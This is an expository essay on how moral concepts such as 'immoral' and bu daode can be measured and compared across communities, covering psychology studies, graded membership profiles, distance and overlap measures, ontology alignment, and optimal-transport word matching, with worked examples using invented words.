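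When researchers asked people for the first immoral act that came to mind, more than 90% of the answers involved someone harming someone else. The time people took to classify an act as immoral also closely matched the time they took to classify it as harmful. In another experiment, participants read about acts that seem wrong but have no obvious victim. They described these acts as harmful, especially when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they weren't inventing a justification afterwards. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray therefore argue that acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and vice versa.

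The theory allows for cultural differences in what people perceive as harm. Oriya Hindu Brahmans in India consider it immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's death. They believe that doing so condemns his father's soul to suffering, though an outsider might call this a rule about purity. On this account, the Brahmans and the outsider share a moral template but differ in their beliefs about souls. *The Moral Domain*, a 2025 handbook chapter, likewise describes perceptions of harm as "culturally flexible".

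The Chinese results are a difficulty for this view, because mainland participants agreed with Americans about what was harmful but used *bu daode* quite differently from the way Americans used "immoral". A defender could reply that *bu daode* is the wrong word for testing a theory of morality, but that would also weaken the case for the theory, since much of its evidence comes from asking English speakers what they call "immoral". A defender could also make the concept of harm more flexible, but if any act that people condemn counts as harmful in their eyes, "harm" no longer helps to predict which acts a community will condemn.

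A different objection is that the experiments confused harm with injustice. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* that people accept that jailing a violent criminal makes the criminal suffer, but don't think it is wrong. They also object that Schein and Gray counted murder, theft and adultery as examples of harm, although all three are typically also unjust. They add that the word "harmful", as ordinarily used, often already implies wrongdoing.

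They therefore asked 155 Americans to describe something wrong that they had recently witnessed or heard about, and to rate it. They measured harm by whether the act caused pain or affected someone's wellbeing, and injustice by whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest. Both scores predicted how wrong people considered the act, but injustice predicted it better (a standardised weight of 0.48, compared with 0.29 for harm). In further studies, Americans and Greeks judged ten invented acts, including kicking a dog, burning a flag in private and cursing one's parents. Injustice mattered again, as did impurity and disrespect for authority. Piazza adds that people can see harm, injustice and disrespect in the same act, and that all three can contribute to their judgment.

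This comparison may favour injustice because of its wording rather than how people judge. "Unfair", "selfish" and "dishonest" are thick words that already contain some condemnation, while "caused someone pain" only describes what happened, so one would expect the condemning words to follow "wrong" more closely. Royzman and Borislow (2023) also argue, against later defenders of the injustice view, that people sometimes regard an act as unjust without judging it to be wrong. So far, neither harm nor injustice accounts for every case, even in one language.

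### Grouping acts by who would do them

Both sides of this dispute ask which property makes an act immoral. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, instead studied which kinds of violation people associate with one another. They asked 372 Americans questions such as how likely someone who pushes ahead in a long queue would be to drive past an injured man on an empty road. The acts included violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, as well as impolite acts and some morally neutral ones. The six moral categories came from moral foundations theory, an influential list of basic moral concerns.

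If people group two kinds of violation together, they should expect a person who commits one to commit the other. Participants' answers grouped violations of care, fairness, loyalty and authority with plain rudeness, and Landy and Bartels tentatively named this group "propriety". Violations of liberty, such as forcing a daughter to study medicine, were grouped separately, and so were violations of purity, such as viewing deviant pornography. In a later study, participants read about one act and chose which of two others the same person was more likely to commit. When this grouping and one based on moral foundations theory predicted different choices, participants made the choice predicted by this grouping 74% of the time. The advantage shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers accounted for how common each act is.

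Americans asked to list immoral acts and uncultured acts produce two very different lists. When they predict behaviour, however, they seem to group rudeness with cheating and neglecting the injured, which is closer to the Chinese lists. This comparison is limited because Landy and Bartels chose violations that people considered about equally wrong, so murder could not stand out, and asked what a person would do, not which word fits the act. Their categories also may not match the ones people have in mind. Participants put the chance that someone who had committed one purity violation would commit another at only 36%, which suggests that they hardly saw these acts as a group.

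### Why a good example is not a fuller member

A typicality rating is not a degree of membership, so the higher rating for spitting than for killing in Beijing doesn't mean that spitting is "more immoral" there. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed the difference in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983). They asked people to rate how good an example of an odd number various odd numbers were, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). People gave 3 a score of 1.6 and 447 a score of 3.7. They were also quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. Yet when asked directly, people said that a number is either odd or it isn't.

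"Odd number" has a strict definition that everyone in the experiment knew. If it produces the same ratings and reaction times as "bird" or "furniture", those results can't show that a concept lacks a definition or that membership comes in degrees. They may instead reflect how familiar an example is or how easily people recognise it.

Buchtel and colleagues' results show the same gap for moral concepts. Corruption was not among the most common examples of immorality given in Vancouver or Melbourne, but 84% of the Canadian and Australian students called it immoral when they saw it on a list, slightly more than called killing immoral. In Beijing, hardly anyone gave killing as an example, but 42% still agreed that the word for "immoral" applied to it. The loyalty study shows that central features are no more reliable a guide to how people classify cases. Colombians rated being ethical as highly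 central to loyalty, but only 37% classified a described case of someone acting unethically towards siblings as a violation of loyalty.

A percentage from a sorting task cannot by itself distinguish a concept that applies partially from one that people disagree about. If 42% of students call killing *bu daode*, the concept may apply to killing only to some degree, or one group of students may be sure that it applies and another group sure that it doesn't.

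Prototypes also combine badly, as Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. This would be impossible if typicality were the same as membership and if something belonged to a combined category only as much as it belonged to both parts. The same problem arises with moral phrases. A "loyal critic", for example, tells a friend unwelcome truths in private. The American prototype of loyalty includes being on someone's side no matter what, and the typical critic speaks in public, so a loyal critic is a poor example of both. Defenders of prototypes can answer that people use what they know about friendship to work out what the phrase means. But then prototypes alone do not explain its meaning, and a translator who has matched "loyal" and "critic" separately may still misunderstand the phrase.

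In a 2013 paper, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman describe a further complication, which they call dual character concepts. Their best-known example is "scientist". Someone who runs experiments and analyses data all day, but has no interest in finding the truth, is clearly a scientist in one sense. People will also say that, if you think about what it really means to be a scientist, this person is not one at all. People seem to apply two criteria, a set of concrete activities and the ideal those activities are supposed to serve, and a case can satisfy either without the other.

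Some moral words may work the same way. A man who lies to the police to protect a guilty friend stands by that friend, as a loyal person does, but someone who thinks loyalty means caring about a friend's character might say the man isn't truly loyal. Scoring his loyalty as 0.5 would make him look like a borderline case, although he fully meets one criterion and fails the other. Two communities could also agree on a concept's typical examples but have different ideals, or the reverse. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that Confucian ethics values the cultivated character that small daily actions reveal. If *bu daode* depends on an ideal of this kind, a list of examples such as spitting, littering and shouting won't fully explain it.

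The prototype account is still useful for translation, though in a narrower form than the original theory. Typical examples predict what people will think of when they hear a word, and the loyalty study indicates that two communities can differ measurably in emphasis even when they share most of the important features. But typical examples do not determine where a concept stops applying, so researchers also have to ask about unusual cases and allow people to say that an act qualifies in one sense but not in another. A translator may need both kinds of evidence in one conversation. For example, a Beijing student who hears that a neighbour is *bu daode* will probably think of litter or noise before violence. If the neighbour turns out to have killed someone, the student may well condemn the killing completely but reject *bu daode* as a description of it.

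## Can a moral concept be written as a graded distribution?

To compare two communities' concepts as lists of numbers, researchers must first decide what each number measures. One option is a survey percentage, such as the share of Beijing students who call killing *bu daode*.

A membership profile is a list of numbers p₁, p₂, …, pₙ between 0 and 1, one for each of the fixed cases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A strictly defined concept is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, worked out the mathematics of sets to which things belong by degrees. He gave the example of the set of numbers much greater than 1, to which 5 might belong to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2 and 100 to degree 0.95. He accepted that such values are subjective.

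### Shares, degrees and rescaled profiles

A researcher can fill in a profile by recording the share of people who apply the word to each case, or by asking each person how far the word applies and averaging the answers. Suppose ten villagers are asked how far "cruel" applies to the sale of an old horse for meat. If five say "completely" and five say "not at all", the average degree is 0.5, and so is the share who call the sale cruel. If all ten say "about halfway", the average degree is still 0.5, but if they have to answer yes or no, the share who call it cruel could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which way they lean.

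Shares and degrees also combine differently. In Zadeh's system, the degree to which something belongs to both of two sets is the smaller of its two degrees. If selling the horse is cruel to degree 0.5 and disloyal to degree 0.5, it is both cruel and disloyal to degree 0.5. With shares, the answer depends on who holds which opinion. If half the village calls the sale cruel and half calls it disloyal, the share who call it both is 0.5 if the two halves are the same people and 0 if they have no one in common.

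Zadeh also defined the degree to which something is *not* cruel as one minus the degree to which it is cruel. The sale would then be "cruel and not cruel" to degree 0.5, which nobody in the divided village believes. Zadeh called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature", so anyone who treats a survey percentage as a degree of membership has to justify doing so.

Neither kind of profile is a probability distribution, because its numbers need not add up to one. Dividing each number by the total makes them add up to one but changes what they measure. The original number for killing measures how far the word applies to killing, while the rescaled number measures killing's share of the word's total application across the list. The studies that asked people to list immoral acts produced similar figures. The larger the share of examples about stealing, the smaller the share left for everything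 else, even though the students could have condemned every act equally.

### Vague concepts and divided communities

People's answers may differ because they use different criteria, apply the same criterion more or less strictly, or are unsure and might answer differently next month.

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, found a way to separate disagreement about a category's criteria from disagreement about how strictly to apply them. They asked 250 students in Leuven, Belgium, which of 24 items belonged to each of eight everyday categories. If everyone thinks of a sport as something physically demanding, anyone who accepts darts should also accept hiking, which is more demanding. People will differ only in how demanding an activity must be to count. Someone who cares more about rules and competition will instead accept darts before hiking. Verheyen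 and Storms therefore fitted a statistical model to identify groups of people who rank the items differently, while allowing strictness to vary within each group.

One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Sports, tools, fish and insects each needed two, and sciences needed three. The two sports groups were almost equal in size and disagreed about darts and hiking, but their rankings of all 24 items correlated at 0.91, so people can evidently talk about sport for years without noticing that they use the word differently.

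The same test would help with *bu daode*, which more of the Beijing students applied to spitting than to killing. If the students share a criterion, nearly everyone who applied the term to killing should also have applied it to spitting. If some think mainly of harm and others of public conduct, many should have applied it to killing but not to spitting. The percentages could be the same either way, so a researcher would need each student's full set of answers.

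In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) measured how much individuals waver by giving 60 students the same categorisation task twice, about a month apart. The students changed an average of 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight of the 132 items got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members of their category, such as goldfish and hammers.

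Some simple arithmetic shows how repeated answers help. Assume that each person has a fixed probability of saying yes and doesn't remember the earlier answer. If half the community always says yes and half always says no, nobody's answer changes. If everyone is as uncertain as a coin toss, half the answers change. More generally, if *m* is the share who say yes and *c* is the proportion who change their answer, then

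c / (2m(1 − m))

is the part of the variation that comes from individuals wavering. The rest comes from lasting differences between people. With a share of 0.5 and 20% of answers changing, wavering accounts for 40% of the variation and lasting differences for 60%. Those lasting differences could still be differences in strictness, so the researcher also needs to look at which cases each person accepts together.

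Even this doesn't fully separate vagueness from disagreement, because a person can change criteria too. When Verheyen and colleagues fitted their model to both sessions, 73% of the students moved to a different group for at least one of the six categories. A student might think of fish as a zoologist would in one session and as a cook would in the next. Such a change of criterion adds some items and drops others, while a change in strictness alone would tend to do only one or the other.

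Moral judgments also waver. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different dilemmas. The participants answered on a seven-point scale, and again six to eight days later. They changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the question was about what someone should do rather than whether a word applies. Still, if a researcher surveys a moral word only once, some of the apparent disagreement is probably this kind of wavering.

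### A worked comparison

Suppose a translator is considering two words from community B, *brenn* and *osk*, as translations of community A's word *tolva*. For each word, the table gives the share of its community that applies it to each act, with the rescaled number in brackets. All the words and figures are invented.

| Act | *Tolva* (A) | *Brenn* (B) | *Osk* (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.98 (0.43) | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.95 (0.67) |
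| Stealing | 0.90 (0.39) | 0.90 (0.29) | 0.40 (0.28) |
| Spitting in the street | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.80 (0.25) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Rudeness to a parent | 0.30 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.27) | 0.05 (0.04) |

One way to measure the overlap between two profiles is to take the smaller of the two numbers for each act and add these up, then divide by the sum of the larger numbers. The result is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for words that never apply to the same act. For *tolva* and *brenn*, it is

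(0.60 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.30) / (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85) = 1.90 / 3.53 = 0.54.

For *tolva* and *osk*, it is 1.42 / 2.28 = 0.62, so *osk* is the closer match.

Another measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rescaled numbers. It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. The distance is 0.35 between *tolva* and *brenn* and 0.24 between *tolva* and *osk*, so *osk* is again closer to *tolva*.

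However, a single score does not show how two words differ. *Osk* has a lower number than *tolva* for all four acts, which in Zadeh's terms means *tolva* contains *osk*. *Brenn* has a lower number than *tolva* for killing but a much higher one for spitting, so neither word contains the other.

The scores also depend on which acts are listed. Suppose the researcher adds queue-jumping, which 0.10 of community A calls *tolva*, while 0.80 of community B calls it *brenn* and 0.02 calls it *osk*. The overlap with *tolva* falls to 0.46 for *brenn* and 0.61 for *osk*. The communities have not changed, but the list now has another act that resembles spitting, so acts of this kind count for more.

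A different fifth act can reverse the ranking. If the researcher adds adultery instead, with 0.90 for *tolva*, 0.90 for *brenn* and 0.10 for *osk*, the overlap becomes 0.63 for *brenn* and 0.48 for *osk*, so the translator would now choose *brenn*.

This measure of overlap is at least unaffected by harmless acts to which none of the words apply, such as drinking tea, because they add nothing to either sum. But such acts lower the average difference between two profiles. That average is 0.41 for *tolva* and *brenn* over the four acts, and adding 96 harmless acts would reduce it to 0.02, making the words look like synonyms.

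No formula determines which acts belong on the list. Researchers could let each community nominate half the acts, or choose acts by how often people discuss them, but the two methods may produce different answers. A sensible minimum is to report how the scores change when one act is left out. Leaving stealing out of the original list lowers the overlap from 0.54 to 0.38 for *brenn* and raises it from 0.62 to 0.74 for *osk*.

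### What rescaling hides

The two communities almost agree about killing, which 98% of A calls *tolva* and 95% of B calls *osk*. After rescaling, these numbers become 0.43 and 0.67, and the two words now differ most on killing, because *osk* applies to little else and killing makes up more of its total. Similarly, *tolva* and *brenn* apply equally to stealing, but their rescaled numbers differ by 0.11.

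Rescaling can also hide a real difference. If community C's word has half *tolva*'s number for every act (0.49, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.15), the rescaled profiles are identical and the total variation distance is zero. Yet about half of community C would not use its word for killing, while almost everyone in community A would use *tolva*. The overlap before rescaling is 0.5.

Rescaling can make sense when the numbers are ratings, because some groups tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. Dividing each rating by the word's total corrects for this if a group inflates all its ratings by the same factor. It also removes any real difference in how broadly the words apply, so a researcher who rescales should report the original totals too. In the table, these are 2.28 for *tolva*, 3.15 for *brenn* and 1.42 for *osk*.

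Total variation distance doesn't have this problem when the numbers already add up to one. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a way of comparing communities with language models that rates each value, such as security, as absent, weakly expressed or strongly expressed in a response. For each value, every response falls into exactly one group, so the groups' shares form a distribution without rescaling. The equivalent for a moral word would be to take one act at a time and compare the shares of people in each community who answer "no", "partly" and "yes".

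### Concepts as regions

A profile doesn't cover acts that are not on the list. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed an alternative, the theory of conceptual spaces, that can make predictions about them. People learn concepts largely by noticing similarities, and Gärdenfors and Zenker (2015) argue that two older approaches, one modelling thought as symbols and the other as associations, don't handle similarity well. In a conceptual space, the dimensions are features, each thing is a point, similar things lie close together, and a concept is a region. For example, the space of colours has the dimensions hue, lightness and intensity, and "blue" is a region that includes navy and ice blue but not mahogany.

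One way to draw the regions is to mark a typical example of each concept and assign every other point to the nearest example. A penguin counts as a bird because it is closer to a crow than to a trout. This method also allows degrees of membership. If a concept has several good examples, the boundary shifts slightly depending on which one is marked, and the more of these boundaries include a case, the more it belongs to the concept.

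Suppose moral acts had two dimensions, how much they hurt someone and how impolite they are. Killing would be far along the first, while spitting and queue-jumping would be close together, far along the second. If *tolva* covers the harmful acts and *brenn* covers those and most of the impolite ones, an outsider could predict that *brenn* applies to queue-jumping without asking anyone. Comparing the regions the two words cover would also give less weight to near-duplicates such as spitting and queue-jumping.

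Gärdenfors also proposed that natural concepts form convex regions, so that anything between two members is also a member. Zadeh had already defined a graded version, in which a point between two others belongs to the concept at least as much as whichever of the two belongs less. Moral concepts may break this rule. A village that accepts both *keth* and *ruvan* as fair would approve of dividing sacks 20, 20 and 20 or 10, 20 and 30. It might still reject 15, 20 and 25, which is halfway between them, because that division follows neither principle.

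The more serious difficulty is finding dimensions that both communities share. The American and Chinese participants who rated immoral acts agreed far less about which were uncivilised than about which were harmful, so an axis labelled "uncivilised" would put the same act in different places for the two groups. Researchers can avoid choosing dimensions in advance by asking people how similar pairs of acts are and deriving a space from the answers. But one person may consider theft and betrayal similar because both cause suffering, and another because both break trust. Averaging their ratings could produce a space that neither of them uses.

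### Comparing averages and spreads

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two answers are. On a scale from 1 to 10, it treats a change from 9 to 10 the same as a change from 1 to 10. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the change into account. If each set of answers is a pile of earth spread along the scale, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving earth further takes more work. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare language models with people who answered a survey. In one example, the answers of middle-aged American men were spread across a ten-point scale, with 37% choosing 10, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5.

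Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, use a multidimensional version. They took about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had 106 language models answer 242 of its questions in 625 invented situations. They converted all the answers into scores for ten broad values, including security, tradition and benevolence. They then represented each country or model as a cloud of points in ten dimensions and treated the cloud as Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction.

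For two Gaussian distributions on a single scale, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the squared distance is

W² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The first term measures location, or how far apart the averages are, and the other measures the difference in spread. Suppose a country has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then W² is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and 90% of it comes from location. In ten dimensions, the means become points, and the standard deviations become covariance matrices S₁ and S₂, which record how much each score varies and which scores rise and fall together:

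W² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁^½ S₂ S₁^½)^½).

Here "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zhang and colleagues include the spread because a model could match a country's average exactly while showing far less variety than its people.

The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 91.9% of the squared gap came from differences in the distributions' location. The models also varied less than people did. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller total variance than the least varied national group.

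The location result is easier to interpret than the spread result. A country's spread comes from differences between people, but a model's comes from putting the same model in different situations, which is closer to one person wavering than to a community disagreeing. The Gaussian formula also uses only averages and covariances. A community split into two opposed camps can have the same mean and standard deviation as one where most people are near the middle and a few are far out, and the formula would then give a distance of zero between the two communities.

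These distances compare values rather than the meanings of words. People can attach the same importance to security and still disagree about which acts are immoral. But researchers could apply the method to words by treating each person's ratings of a list of acts as a point. The average point would be the community's membership profile, and the covariance matrix would add information about which acts the same people tend to apply the word to. If Beijing students who apply *bu daode* to killing tend not to apply it to spitting, the covariance between those two ratings would be negative.

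Recording how answers about different acts vary together takes far more data than recording each act separately. For 26 acts, a profile has 26 numbers, a covariance matrix has 351 distinct numbers, and a record of how often each full pattern of yes and no answers occurs would need about 67 million. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* warns that estimates of such joint distributions can be unreliable when there are few human responses, and instead compares one value at a time.

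### Reasons, inferences and normative role

Even a perfectly measured profile omits people's reasons, as with the Mongolian and American views of lying, so it can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose two communities condemn killing equally, one because the victim loses a life and the other because a violent death pollutes the ground. They would agree about murder but might disagree about a fatal accident, which pollutes the ground even though nobody intended it. Adding accidents to the list would reveal the difference, but a researcher who doesn't know the communities' reasons probably wouldn't think to add them.

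A profile also leaves out what people infer from the word. If people hear that a neighbour did something *tolva*, they may conclude that the neighbour owes an apology, deserves punishment or cannot be trusted with money. Researchers could compile a separate profile for each conclusion, which would bring them closer to the word's normative role, but they would first have to find out which conclusions matter to the community.

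A translator who relied on the four-act table would choose *osk* for *tolva*, because its overlap is 0.62 and that of *brenn* is 0.54. But suppose that people in community B use *brenn* to blame someone and demand an apology, while *osk* means something like "cursed" and prompts pity. If a visitor from community A called a thief *osk*, the neighbours would think the visitor wanted them to pity the thief.

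## How can one community's concepts be mapped onto another's?

The visitor from community A who called a thief *osk* had relied only on an overlap score. Computer scientists had a similar problem when connecting databases whose designers had sorted the same things into different categories. They solved it by recording a named relation between two concepts as well as a score.

### What a correspondence contains

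In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary made up of categories and statements about how they relate. A hospital's ontology might include the statements that hepatitis B is a viral disease and that nothing is both a disease and a drug. Another hospital may divide diseases differently, and ontology alignment is the task of linking the two hospitals' categories.

Euzenat (2014), in *The category of networks of ontologies*, defines a correspondence as a triple ⟨e, e′, r⟩, which states that relation r holds between concept e in one ontology and concept e′ in the other. An alignment, or mapping, is a set of correspondences. In Euzenat's examples, the relation depends on the sets of things the two concepts apply to:

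- Two concepts are equivalent if the sets are the same.
- One concept is narrower than another if its set falls entirely within the other's, and the other is then the broader one.
- Two concepts are disjoint if the sets have nothing in common.

Euzenat's definition also allows other relations. Moral concepts will often need the "overlapping" relation, which holds when two sets share some members but each also has members the other lacks.

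According to *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2021), people often publish concept mappings as two-column files with no information about how the paired concepts relate. The standard it proposes adds the relation, a record of who or what made the mapping, and a confidence score. In *OxO2* (2025), which describes a tool for browsing such mappings, this score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses confidence that the mapping is correct.

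A speaker's confidence about how two words relate is easy to confuse with how much the words overlap. A bilingual speaker might be 95% sure that *osk* is narrower than *tolva*, even though *osk* covers well under two thirds of the cases that *tolva* does. A confidence of 0.5 that two words are equivalent could mean that the speaker has no idea, and it doesn't mean that half of one word's cases fall under the other.

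### How programs propose correspondences and find contradictions

Matchers are programs that propose correspondences. They draw on four kinds of evidence, which Vernie and Grabmair (2026) list in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*:

- **Names.** Similar labels, or labels that a dictionary pairs, suggest a match.
- **Structure.** Two categories probably match if the categories above and below them do.
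- **Instances.** If two libraries own many of the same books, a matcher can check which ones each library files under a given heading. A membership profile does the same with acts.
- **Logical rules.** A rule that nothing is both a disease and a drug excludes some matches.

Matching concepts by name can produce wrong pairs. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, aligned two British data standards, one for exchanging defence and security information and one for describing buildings and infrastructure. Both have a category called "event". In the defence standard, an event lasts for some time and has participants, but in the other it is an instant with no participants. The defence standard's "event" corresponds to the other standard's "activity". Two established matching tools and both language models that Rovai tested nevertheless paired the two "events". One language model got only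 six of twelve pairs right, and the other got seven.

A reasoner, a program that works out what a set of statements implies, can catch some of these mistakes. Suppose one community counts nothing as both immoral and bad manners, while another counts all bad manners as immoral, much as the similar lists for *bu daode* and *bu wenming* suggest. If a mapping equates the communities' words for "immoral", and likewise their words for "bad manners", then any instance of bad manners would be both immoral and not immoral. The reasoner will therefore derive that bad manners cannot exist.

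This mapping is logically consistent, because all its statements could be true in a world where nobody is ever rude. Checking for contradictions would therefore miss the problem. The same thing happened when Rovai treated an expert's list of 13 close matches between the British standards as equivalences. The combined system passed the consistency check, but 100 categories in the defence standard, including "witness" and "customer", could no longer have any members. The cause was a single match with an already defective category in the other standard. The combined system also implied 218 statements that neither standard makes about how categories within one standard relate, such as that an investigation is a state.

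Repair programs usually delete correspondences that cause contradictions. Rovai's method first weakens them where possible, by replacing "equivalent" with "narrower" or choosing a broader target. Of ten pairs of categories, five were fully equivalent, four matched in one direction only, and one needed a broader target. The same repair works when two communities disagree about whether bad manners are immoral. If the first community's "immoral" is narrower than the second's, rude acts can be immoral in the second sense but not the first, without contradiction.

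This method depends on explicit rules, but communities seldom write down which of their moral words exclude each other. A reasoner would therefore have fewer rules to use for moral concepts, and researchers would need to rely more on cases.

### Why experts still check the result

Gangemi, Sousa and colleagues (2026) describe a typical workflow in *An ontology for cross-sectoral crisis management*. They are building a shared vocabulary for European agencies that deal with epidemics, floods and other emergencies, and they link it to existing medical and disaster vocabularies in five steps:

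1. They choose the vocabularies to link.
2. Several matchers propose correspondences.
3. They pool the proposals, giving priority to those with high confidence scores or on which several matchers agree.
4. Experts in the field accept or reject the proposals.
5. A reasoner checks that the accepted ones introduce no contradictions.

Gangemi and colleagues keep the experts involved because a wrong link could lead to a wrong decision in an emergency. The words can also be ambiguous. United Nations terminology distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a hazardous event, in which the hazard occurs, but an EU regulation on health emergencies uses "threat" for both. A matcher that has only the word cannot tell which meaning is intended, whereas an expert can work it out by reading the regulation.

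Language models can now write reasons for the links they propose between concepts, which makes weak proposals harder to spot. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) reports an expert review of 429 links that a model had proposed and justified. It concludes that a scientifically plausible justification doesn't guarantee a valid link, and that people who rely on the justifications alone risk accepting invalid links.

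Experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another. The field's annual comparison of matchers allows for both (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*). In one test, a simulated expert gives the wrong answer up to 30% of the time. In another, a group of people provides the reference answers, and each correspondence's score is the share of the group who accept it. The second approach suits moral words better because bilingual speakers may well disagree about whether *rättvis* means "fair".

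### Measuring coverage in both directions

To choose between "equivalent", "narrower" and "overlapping" for two graded concepts, a researcher needs two numbers instead of one. The coverage of concept X by concept Y is the part of X that falls within Y:

coverage of X by Y = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the degrees to which the two words apply to act i. In the invented table of four acts, *tolva* and *brenn* share 1.90. *Tolva* totals 2.28, so *brenn* covers 1.90 / 2.28 = 0.83 of it. *Brenn* totals 3.15, so *tolva* covers 1.90 / 3.15 = 0.60 of it.

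The researcher can also combine community B's two words into the concept "*brenn* or *osk*" and give each act the larger of its two numbers.

| B's concept | Coverage of *tolva* by it | Coverage of it by *tolva* | Relation to *tolva* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brenn* | 0.83 | 0.60 | overlapping |
| *Osk* | 0.62 | 1.00 | narrower |
| *Brenn* or *osk* | 0.99 | 0.64 | broader |

When *tolva* is matched with *brenn*, each concept has a remainder, the part that the match leaves out. *Tolva* applies more to killing (by 0.38), and *brenn* applies more to spitting (by 0.70) and rudeness to a parent (by 0.55). When *tolva* is matched with *osk*, only *tolva* has a remainder, mainly stealing (0.50) and rudeness (0.25). The combined concept covers all of *tolva* except 0.03 of killing, but it still includes the extra spitting and rudeness.

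These labels depend on a cut-off. If coverage of 0.95 counts as complete, *brenn* overlaps with *tolva*, but if 0.80 is enough, *brenn* is broader than *tolva*. Some cut-off is necessary because survey figures are never exact. With a hundred people in each community, a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. A mapping should therefore report the two coverage figures and the cut-off along with the label.

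If the numbers are shares of people, they give only a range for the combined concept. For killing, 60% of community B say *brenn* and 95% say *osk*, so between 95% and 100% would use at least one of the words. When all four acts are treated this way, *tolva*'s coverage of the combined concept could be from 0.61 to 0.65. To find the actual figure, the researcher would need to know which people use both words.

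*Osk* keeps the label "narrower than *tolva*" whichever act the researcher removes from the list, but adding a new case could change the label. If *osk* means something like "cursed", people might apply it to a family whose house was struck by lightning, which nobody in community A would call *tolva*.

Ontology researchers use "complex correspondence" for a link that involves more than two concepts. One example from the 2025 evaluation equates "accepted paper" in one conference database with "paper whose decision is acceptance" in another. Linking *tolva* to "*brenn* or *osk*" is also a complex correspondence, and it is the best match by coverage. But people in community B use *brenn* to blame someone and *osk* to express pity, so a speaker who wants to accuse a neighbour cannot use the two interchangeably. A useful dictionary entry would list *brenn* for accusations, with a note that it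 also covers spitting and rudeness and that about four in ten people would not use it for killing.

### Matching concepts without shared cases

To calculate coverage, researchers have to show both communities the same acts. Sometimes they have only texts, or each community's judgments about how similar its own words are. The comparison of word neighbours in 41 languages required a dictionary but no shared acts, and Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport requires neither.

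Ordinary optimal transport, the method behind the Wasserstein distance, requires the distance from each point in one system to each point in the other. These distances aren't meaningful when the systems are separately trained embeddings. Rotating all the French embeddings, for example, would change their distances from the English ones but not from one another. The Gromov-Wasserstein version therefore compares the distances within one system to the distances within the other. If two words are close together in the first system, their counterparts should be close together in the second.

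Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used this method to translate words. With squared differences, it looks for the lowest possible value of

Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

where the sum runs over all i and k in the first system and all j and l in the second. Dᵢₖ is the distance between concepts i and k in the first system, and D′ⱼₗ is the distance between concepts j and l in the second. Γᵢⱼ is how much of concept i the matching assigns to concept j. If it assigns i to j and k to l, the formula adds a penalty for any difference between the two distances. Every concept has a fixed weight, and the matching has to use all of it.

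Suppose community A has word 1 for cruelty, word 2 for betrayal and word 3 for bad manners. People there rate cruelty and betrayal as similar (a distance of 0.2) and place both far from bad manners (0.8 for cruelty and 0.7 for betrayal). Community B has three words, *a*, *b* and *c*, that nobody has translated. The distance is 0.75 between *a* and *b*, 0.25 between *a* and *c*, and 0.8 between *b* and *c*.

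If each word has exactly one counterpart, there are six possible matchings. For each, one can take the three pairs of words, square the difference between the two distances and add up the results. When cruelty is *c*, betrayal is *a* and bad manners is *b*, the sum is

(0.2 − 0.25)² + (0.8 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.75)² = 0.005.

| Cruelty | Betrayal | Bad manners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | *a* | *b* | 0.005 |
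| *a* | *c* | *b* | 0.015 |
| *b* | *a* | *c* | 0.505 |
| *b* | *c* | *a* | 0.565 |
| *a* | *b* | *c* | 0.615 |
| *c* | *b* | *a* | 0.665 |

The full formula counts each pair twice and multiplies by the weights, which changes the costs but not their order.

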